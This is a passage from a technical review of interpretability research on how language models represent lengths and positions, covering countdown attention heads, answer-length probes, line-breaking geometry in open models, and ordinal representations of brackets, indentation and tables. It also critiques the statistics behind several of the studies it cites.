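All of these patches shortened the expected string, as the earlier ones had shortened the sentence. The predicted end followed the new length from 10 to 24 characters. Merely confusing the model might also make it stop early, but wouldn't explain this pattern. Patching in longer lengths would still be a good check, because the model would have to continue the string past the length of both earlier examples.

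The test shows that the closing delimiters are enough to set the expected length. Because the researchers replaced the activations at every layer, the test doesn't show which heads read the delimiters. The evidence that the countdown heads read them comes from comparing vectors.

### One representation for words and characters

If the countdown heads handle both kinds of task, their keys for a stated length and an inferred length should be similar. Dunefsky and colleagues compared the heads' shared keys in three places: the "-word" token in requests for a sentence of $k$ words, the closing delimiters of base64 strings, and the closing delimiters of DNA sequences (which begin with 5'- and end with -3').

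When a key from one type of prompt was compared with keys for every length in another type, the cosine similarity rose to a single peak and fell on either side, so each length had one best match. The best-matching length increased steadily with the original length, and a straight line fit to these pairs of lengths had an $r^2$ between 0.93 and 0.97.

The researchers interpret the slope of the line as a conversion rate between units. If a request for 5 words best matched a string of 15 characters, a request for 10 words should best match one of 30. The high $r^2$ values don't establish that the rate is constant. For lengths spread evenly upwards from zero, a straight line would still fit with an $r^2$ of 0.96 if one length grew only as the square root of the other. The figures do support the weaker claim that the keys put lengths in the same order whether the task counts words or characters,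 and whether or not the prompt gives a number.

Patching could test whether the two kinds of length are interchangeable for the heads. One could patch the key for a 10-word request into the closing delimiters of the base64 strings and check whether the model predicts the end of the next string at the matching number of characters. Dunefsky and colleagues report no such patch between tasks.

### Matching the position with the target

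To attend at the right time, a countdown head also needs information about the current position. The researchers examined this with base64 strings of 5 to 49 characters. For each countdown head, they took the keys at the closing delimiter of the second string and the queries at every position in the third. They subtracted the mean key and mean query, which leaves only the parts that vary, and calculated the cosine similarities between keys and queries.

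For heads 24 and 30, the query at a given character position was most similar to the key for a string of about that many characters. For example, a query at the 20th character matched a key for 20 characters better than one for 10 or 40. Head 28 differed slightly in that its early queries matched keys for longer strings, which is consistent with its tendency to be active earlier in a sentence.

The similarities had the same ringing as the character counts in Haiku. Along their three main directions of variation, the keys and the queries each formed a curve, and points for the same length and position lay close together. The researchers conclude that Llama uses the same geometric arrangement as Haiku.

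Haiku's boundary heads cover different distances from the margin because each shifts the two curves by a different amount, whereas two of Llama's three heads seem to apply almost no shift. These two may differ in how broadly they respond, with head 24 starting to attend earlier and head 30 starting only at the end, but the comparison of best matches doesn't show this.

The evidence is also observational. Gurnee and colleagues supported their account of the geometry in Haiku with ablation and patching, but nobody moved a query or key along its curve in Llama to see whether the string ended earlier or later. The delimiter patches change the stored length, but they also change everything else at those tokens.

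The position information could also come from rotary encoding, which makes the score depend on the distance in tokens to the delimiter as well. This distance grows as the third string gets longer, so a key for a string of 20 characters could make the score peak at roughly the corresponding token distance, even if the query carried no count. The curve of queries would be evidence against this explanation if it comes from vectors recorded before the rotation. After the rotation, every query reflects its position in the text automatically. Dunefsky and colleagues don't specify which vectors they used.

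Two of the paper's three authors, Gurnee and Ameisen, also wrote the study of Haiku. They knew what kind of curve to look for and used similar plots to find it, so the replication is less independent than one by a separate group would be.

### Searching unlabelled text for other countdowns

Having found the heads on a task of their own design, the researchers searched ordinary text for other places where the model might use them. They ran the model on many sentence-planning prompts and recorded the attention output of layer 18 at each position. For a given number $r$ of words remaining, they made a probe by subtracting averages:

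$$p_r = \bar{h}_{r} - \bar{h}_{\text{other}}$$

Here $\bar{h}_{r}$ is the average output when $r$ words remain, and $\bar{h}_{\text{other}}$ is the average at all other positions. The dot product of $p_r$ with the layer's output on a new text should be high where the model is about $r$ words from an expected end.

The researchers cut 10,000 samples from the Pile, a large open text dataset, into equal-sized chunks and applied the probes to them. They ignored the first token of each chunk because its values were abnormally high, and kept any chunk in which another token reached a value of 1.0. They also searched 5,000 conversations from a public dataset of chats with language models. Claude Opus 4.6 summarised and labelled the passages, and the researchers picked the interesting ones by hand. All the examples come from the probes for one or two words remaining.

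| Text | Length to count towards | How the model could know it |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets quoted in news articles | Up to 280 characters | Familiarity with the format |
| DNA sequences | Length of the earlier sequences | The earlier sequences |
| SHA-256 hashes | 64 characters | The prefix "sha256" |
| Cells in plain-text tables | Width of the cells above | The previous row |
| Haiku poems | 5, 7 and 5 syllables | Familiarity with the form |
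| Coin tosses written as H and T | A stated number of tosses | Earlier in the same answer |
| A number rounded to many digits | About 15 digits | The user's request |

The DNA example gave the researchers the idea for the experiments with repeated strings. Here the search produced a prediction about how the model infers lengths, which patching then supported for base64 strings. The other examples have no such follow-up.

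SHA-256 hashes are more convincing examples than tweets. A hash is a fingerprint of a piece of data, and its characters look random, so if the probe responds near the end of one, the wording can't be the reason. Most tweets can't exceed 280 characters, but many end well before that, so a countdown to 280 wouldn't predict where they stop. The model may instead predict the end of a tweet from its phrasing or a closing remark.

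The haiku example is also mixed. The probe's output was high on most of the poem's tokens and highest on the newline after the second line, but negative on the newline after the first. Dunefsky and colleagues suggest that this may be because they built the probe from positions two words before an end.

A high value on the probe also doesn't mean that the three countdown heads caused it, because the probe uses the combined output of every attention head in layer 18. The probe may pick up grammar, too. All the sentences used to build it end in a requested word such as "telescope", so the positions just before the end often hold an article or an adjective. Part of the probe could therefore represent that a noun is coming.

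Measuring each head's contribution on the new passages would address the first problem, and disabling the three heads there would show whether the model needs them to finish a hash or a table cell. It would also help to know how many high-scoring passages had nothing to do with length. The hand-picked examples show a wide range of possible uses, but not how common those uses are.

### Probes for the length of a whole answer

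Even when a user asks an open question with no target length, the model's activations on the prompt contain information about how long the answer will be. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes, which are small nonlinear networks, to predict an answer's length from these activations before the model had written anything. The predictions correlated strongly with the true lengths in instruction-tuned models. Most models did much worse than the probes when asked directly how long their answers would be.

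In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk and colleagues used linear probes on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One probe, applied at the end of the prompt, predicts the answer's total length. Another predicts the number of tokens remaining at each point in the answer. On natural-language questions, the first probe's average error was 57 to 88 percent of the error from always guessing the median length.

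For Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics problems, guessing the median gave an average error of 58.7 tokens. A regression on the prompt's length and vocabulary reduced this to 50.5, and the probe reduced it to 42.3. No probe could have reached zero error, because the model generates its words partly at random. Its answers to the same question typically differed in length by 30 to 35 tokens.

On most of the datasets and models, the second probe was more accurate than subtracting one per token from the estimate at the end of the prompt, so the activations must contain newer information about the remaining length. In one experiment with Qwen3-4B, the predicted remaining length rose by about 73 tokens on average when the model wrote "Wait", a word that often begins a correction. The model may have revised its estimate, but the probe may also have learned that long passages tend to follow "Wait".

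The researchers then added the probe's direction to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B at layer 24. Answers averaged between 155 and 283 tokens, depending on the sign and strength of the change, compared with 227 normally. The researchers chose this layer and range of strengths after looking at the results, and other layers behaved less regularly. They didn't try random directions for comparison. They acknowledge that steering shows the direction can control length but doesn't show that the model normally uses it.

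Patching in Llama-3.1-70B provides stronger evidence on that question. It transfers the activations that the model itself produces for another length, and for the base64 strings the predicted end moves close to that length. A countdown head reads a limit from the text, however, while the probes of Merzouk and colleagues estimate the length of an answer that has no set limit. Such an answer may be short because the problem is easy, even if no head counts down to its end.

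A countdown also requires an estimate of how much the model has already written. In *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained small nonlinear networks to predict how many tokens of a summary a model had generated so far. Using the attention output of the second layer in Llama-2-7B-Chat, the networks predicted this count with an $R^2$ between 0.95 and 0.99. In Llama-2-13B-Chat, the researchers multiplied a few of the most informative numbers in the same layer's attention output by positive or negative factors, which made the summaries shorter or longer when the prompts were the most detailed.

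*LARFT* (2026) found that probes could predict an answer's final length at its first token only from about layer 10 onwards, but could read the length at the last token from the early layers. Llama-3.1-70B may follow the same order, counting the text so far in early layers and comparing that count with the target length in layer 18. Dunefsky and colleagues didn't trace how the count reaches the queries of the countdown heads, so the heads that do the counting in Llama are still unidentified.

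## Whether other models and tasks show the same structure

The account of counting heads and boundary heads comes from a single model whose weights are private. Researchers have since looked for parts of the same structure in open models, but most of their work concerns the curve that represents the character count rather than the heads that build and read that curve.

### Line-breaking in open models

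In February 2026, Viacheslav Sinii and Nikita Balagansky of T-Tech repeated the early steps of the Haiku study on open models. They took 1,000 web documents that contained no newlines, wrapped them at 150 characters, and labelled each token with the number of characters since the last newline. Some tokenizers merge a newline with neighbouring spaces, so Sinii and Balagansky counted a prediction as correct if the model's most likely next token contained a newline. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to predict the character count.

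| Models | Newline accuracy | Model probed | Best layer | Probe $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, small to XL | 12 to 20% | GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 |
| Pythia-160m | 36% | Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.74 |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-2 | 71 to 78% | Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.87 |
| Gemma-3 | 64 to 75% | Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B and larger | 61 to 68% | Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.85 |
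| Llama-3.1-8B | Not reported | Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.79 |

The accuracy figures cover only the places where a line really ended, so a model that predicted a newline after every word would score 100 percent. The rate of false newlines would make these figures more informative.

GPT-2-XL has about 1.5 billion parameters, nearly four times as many as Pythia-410m, but it placed 20 percent of the newlines correctly and Pythia-410m placed 64 percent. Qwen3-0.6B is also larger than Pythia-410m and reached only 39 percent. Size therefore can't explain Pythia's lead. T-Tech suggests that the training data does, which is plausible because GPT-2 was trained on web pages, while Pythia was trained on the Pile, which includes many of the usual sources of fixed-width text. The comparison doesn't isolate the data, because the two families also differ in other ways, such as how they encode position. Size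 does matter among models with the same training data, since accuracy rose from 36 percent in the smaller Pythia model in the table to 64 percent in the larger one.

The probe results don't explain these differences in accuracy. Probes read the character count about equally well in the two Pythia models, although one is far better at breaking lines. The larger model may be better at inferring the width, comparing it with the count, or predicting the next word in general. The probe $R^2$ is low for Gemma-3-4B, even though every Gemma-3 model that T-Tech tested predicted at least 64 percent of the newlines.

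An $R^2$ of 0.87 also leaves sizable errors. If the counts are spread evenly from 0 to 149, it corresponds to a typical error of 16 characters, and Llama's 0.79 corresponds to 20. Multiplying the number of tokens by their average length could do better, with an $R^2$ of about 0.94 if token lengths typically differ from the average by 2.5 characters. The probes therefore don't establish that these models take each token's length into account, as Haiku's counting heads do.

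### Later layers and a single width

The layer where a probe works best ranges from 3 to 18, and T-Tech contrasts this with Haiku, where a linear probe reaches 0.985 after the first two layers. The difference is real but smaller than these figures suggest, because a probe may work best well after the first layer with a usable count, and Haiku's count also became sharper up to at least layer 3.

Using a single width also complicates the comparison. If every line is 150 characters wide, the characters remaining are always 150 minus the character count. Once a model has inferred the width, a probe trained to predict the count can succeed by reading the characters remaining instead. In Haiku, features for characters remaining appear about a third of the way through the model. The probe's best layer in Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, is about a quarter of the way through, and the probe there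 may be reading a mixture of the two quantities. Gurnee and colleagues could separate these quantities because their texts had widths from 15 to 150.

Some of the structure resembles Haiku's. T-Tech searched dictionaries that other researchers had trained for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-2, looking for the features whose average activation varied most with the character count. Many rise and fall over a limited range, such as one in Llama that peaks near 62 characters. The peaks of the top 20 features in each model cover almost the whole line. In Llama and Gemma, the average activations stay close to their original curve when projected onto these features' directions. Automatically generated descriptions of the features often missed their connection with position. Gurnee and colleagues had the same difficulty when they read examples by hand.

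The curves are simpler than Haiku's. In every model except GPT-2, three directions account for 94 to 98 percent of the variation among the average activations, whereas in Haiku it takes six to reach 95 percent. This fits the larger probe errors, because a curve with fewer dimensions separates neighbouring counts less well.

### Whether the curve repeats every 155 characters

T-Tech also reports that the curve rotates with a regular period. They plotted the average activations along the first two principal components, measured each point's angle around the centre, and fitted a straight line to the angles. The period, which is the number of steps the fitted line would take to complete a full turn, was 154.7 for Llama, 154.2 for Qwen3-8B and 155.1 for Gemma-2-9B. T-Tech gives these periods in tokens, but the steps are characters. A period of 155 tokens would be nearly 700 characters, or more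 than four lines.

The period is suspiciously close to the width of 150, and the data don't contain a full turn. Llama's points move by an average of 1.94 degrees per character, which adds up to 289 degrees over the line. A curve that never repeats could give much the same result. Suppose we place the count $c$ at the point

$$\left(\cos\frac{\pi c}{150},\ \cos\frac{2\pi c}{150}\right)$$

These points lie on the parabola $y = 2x^2 - 1$. PCA often produces an arch like this from a sequence that changes gradually from one end to the other. The angle around the centre turns by 270 degrees along the arch, and the same straight-line fit gives a period of about 170 characters with an $R^2$ of 0.99. If the arch covered 300 characters instead, the fitted period would double to 340. The fit for Llama has an $R^2$ of 0.98, which is no better than the fit for the arch, so it doesn't show that the model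 has a cycle.

The report also describes the direction of rotation as depending on the model, because Llama's points turn anticlockwise and Gemma's turn clockwise. This difference has no meaning, since PCA doesn't determine which end of each axis is positive, and flipping one axis reverses the rotation.

Longer lines would show whether the period comes from the model or from the analysis. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) fitted the period for Llama-3.1-8B at the same width and layer and also got about 155 characters. An ideal helix with that period accounted for 69 percent of the variation in three chosen directions of the activations for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18 percent when the counts went up to 300. A true 155-character cycle would have taken the curve around almost twice over that longer range, but the curve didn't make a second turn.

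The researchers chose the three directions using lines of 150 characters, so a second turn could still exist in other directions. They also didn't fit a new period to the longer lines. The result still favours the simpler explanation that the reported period reflects line length.

### Changing the count in Llama

Todd and colleagues provide causal evidence, which T-Tech's probes couldn't. They measured how far Llama-3.1-8B's first predicted newline was from the correct place. On 150-character lines, the average error rose from 7.6 to 22.5 characters when they deleted the three main directions of the character-count averages at layer 5. Deleting three random directions had no effect. So Llama-3.1-8B, like Haiku, depends on a small subspace that contains the count.

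They then tried to improve the model by changing how it represents the count. They trained a LoRA, a small set of additional weights, in the first six layers, with a training objective that moved the activations at layer 5 towards an ideal shape without rewarding newline prediction. The table compares several such objectives with ordinary training on the text. Errors are averaged over widths up to 300.

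| Training objective | Average error in characters |
|---|---|
| No further training | 13.5 |
| Ideal helix | 7.3 |
| Correct count from a linear probe | 7.9 |
| Counts evenly spaced on a line | 8.4 |
| Ideal helix in random directions | 10.6 |
| Correct next token | 4.6 |

A cleaner representation of the count led to better line breaks, which is good evidence that the model uses that representation. The evidence that its shape is curved is weaker. The helix did better than the evenly spaced line by only about one character, and a helix in random directions removed almost half as much error as the one in the chosen directions.

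The three trained directions account for only part of the improvement. When the researchers copied the improved values in those directions into the original model, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9. Deleting the same directions had little effect on lines of up to 150 characters, unlike deleting the main directions of the averages. Llama therefore probably doesn't use the count in exactly the helical form that the probes found. Todd and colleagues didn't examine which attention heads write or read the count.

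### Brackets, indentation, tables and numbers

Many other tasks require a model to track an ordered quantity. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) covers four such tasks in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B: tracking how deeply a bracket is nested, how far a line of Python code is indented, the position of a cell in a table, and the number of digits in a number. Bassi and Tomar averaged the residual stream for each value, such as each indentation level, and then examined what the attention heads do to these averages.

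Their main measure is a twist score. Write $\bar h_v$ for the average activation for the value $v$. A head's query matrix turns it into $\bar q_v = W_Q \bar h_v$. For every pair of values, one measures the distance between the averages before and after this step. The score is one minus the correlation between the two sets of distances:

$$\text{twist} = 1 - \operatorname{corr}\big(\|\bar h_u - \bar h_v\|,\ \|\bar q_u - \bar q_v\|\big)$$

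Here is an invented example with three values. In the residual stream, the averages are at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (3, 4).

| What the head's query matrix does | Distances between values 0 and 1, 1 and 2, 0 and 2 | Twist score |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the points as they are | 3, 4, 5 | 0 |
| Rotates all three points | 3, 4, 5 | 0 |
| Keeps only the vertical direction | 0, 4, 4 | 0.13 |
| Keeps only the horizontal direction | 3, 0, 3 | 1 |

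The score measures how much a head distorts one set of points, whereas the twist in Haiku lines up two curves. Detecting the twist requires both the queries and the keys, but the score uses only the queries. A rotation also leaves all distances unchanged, so a head that only rotated the counts, as in the circle example for boundary heads, would score zero. A high score can simply mean that the head ignores one of the directions in which the values differ.

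These are the highest scores of any head in each model. Bassi and Tomar give no such scores for table columns.

| Quantity | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indentation | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Number of digits | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.72 |
| Table row | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Bracket depth | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

Bassi and Tomar describe Qwen's heads as twisting 4 to 10 times as strongly as Gemma's for indentation and numbers, but the figures in the table give a ratio between 2.4 and 3.8. Bassi and Tomar suggest that rotary encoding may be responsible, but Gemma uses rotary encoding too.

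The high twist scores in Qwen might instead come from a few tokens with enormous activations, which the first token of a text often has. Such tokens could explain why a single direction suddenly accounts for nearly all the variation among the averages for indentation and for table rows in Qwen's middle layers. If the first token counts towards indentation level 0, it could pull that average far from the others. Any head that did not read from that direction would then get a high twist score, whatever it did with indentation. Repeating the analysis without the first tokens would test this.

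### Does the order survive?

A distorted curve may still have its values in the right order. To check this, Bassi and Tomar calculated the rank correlation between the positions of the projected averages along their main direction and the true order. They ignored the sign because the direction could point either way, so a correlation of 1 means the orders match. For the heads in Qwen with high twist scores, the correlation was at least 0.77 for indentation and at most 0.23 for numbers.

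They take the indentation result as the same behaviour as in Haiku. But there are only six indentation levels, and six values in random order reach a correlation of 0.77 or more about one time in ten. For example, the order 2, 1, 0, 3, 4, 5 reaches 0.77. Several heads are less likely to reach this level by coincidence, but the heads in a layer all start from the same six averages, so they don't provide independent evidence. The check does distinguish indentation from numbers, but it doesn't show that any head compares an indentation level with a target.

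Bassi and Tomar also patched the three main directions for each quantity, replacing a token's activation along them with that of a token with a different value, and measured how much worse a probe performed. For indentation in Qwen, the probe's accuracy fell from 90 to 38 percent, while patching random directions changed almost nothing. The explanation could hardly have failed this test, because the probe relies on the differences between values, and the patch replaces them with those for a wrong value. The researchers say the result shows where the information is concentrated, but not that the model's output depends on it. The dispute over subspace patching in the previous tests concerned changes in a model's output, which this experiment didn't measure.

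### The weak case of brackets

The averages for bracket depth lie almost on a straight line, with a single direction accounting for over 90 percent of the variation among them. In Haiku, the count alone determines the position along the curve, but the curve bends through six dimensions. Bassi and Tomar present bracket depth as one of the clearest matches with Haiku because of that single direction. This confuses two meanings of "one-dimensional", since a curve can be described by one number without lying along a straight line.

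The bracket averages may not form a line with evenly spread values. In Gemma-2-2B, depth 0 has a distinct direction, and the averages for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical. If ten points coincide and an eleventh lies elsewhere, a single direction accounts for all the variation, so one outlier is enough to produce the result. Such a representation would distinguish text outside brackets from text inside them but would carry little information about nesting depth.

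The probes support the same conclusion. They predicted the depth with over 99 percent accuracy on the training data but only 53 to 57 percent on test data. Guessing among eleven equally common depths would give 9 percent, so only part of what the probes learned carried over to new examples.

A bracket token alone doesn't determine its depth. In "(()())" the three opening brackets are identical, but they are at depths 1, 2 and 2. A model can get the depth only by keeping track of the earlier brackets, much as it can get a character count only from the earlier tokens on the line. This contradicts Bassi and Tomar's explanation of the simple geometry, which is that a bracket token already gives its depth. That would leave the heads nothing to compute.

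The evidence is stronger for indentation and table columns. The probes reached about 94 percent on test data for indentation, at least 98 percent for columns, and 75 to 82 percent for rows. These results show that the models represent the quantities, but not that they represent them as a rippled curve.

### Rows and columns in Haiku

Gurnee and colleagues also found that Haiku represents position within tables. Markdown, a plain-text format, separates table cells with vertical bars. Knowing the column helps the model predict whether the next cell holds a name or a number. On 20 synthetic tables, one family of features was active at the vertical bars of particular rows, and another at the bars of particular columns.

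The researchers trained probes for the row and column numbers in larger tables. The probe directions showed the same ringing as the character count, and in three dimensions they formed the baseball-seam shape. Of the quantities discussed here, table position most closely matches the character count, apart from the targets of the countdown heads in Llama-3.1-70B. This match covers only the representations, because the researchers didn't trace the heads that count rows or columns. No rotation can slide a baseball seam along itself, so a head might be unable to match rows the way boundary heads match counts with widths, unless the full representation has more dimensions.

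### The missing evidence about heads

No study appears to have identified counting heads or boundary heads for line-breaking in an open model. T-Tech and Todd et al. examined the residual stream. Bassi and Tomar examined heads, but on other tasks and with a score that can't detect whether two curves align. The countdown heads are the closest replication for individual heads, but they belong to a different circuit.

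Gurnee and colleagues shared attribution graphs of a line-breaking prompt for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, which anyone can explore in an online interface. The graphs use transcoders, which are dictionaries trained to reproduce what an MLP computes from its input, and they leave out QK circuits. The researchers released the graphs without an analysis, so they don't yet confirm that either model uses the same stages as Haiku.

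To find boundary heads in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, researchers could wrap texts at many widths and repeat the comparison of count and width probes that revealed the twist in Haiku. Both models are small enough to check every head, with 208 in Gemma-2-2B and 1,152 in Qwen3-4B.
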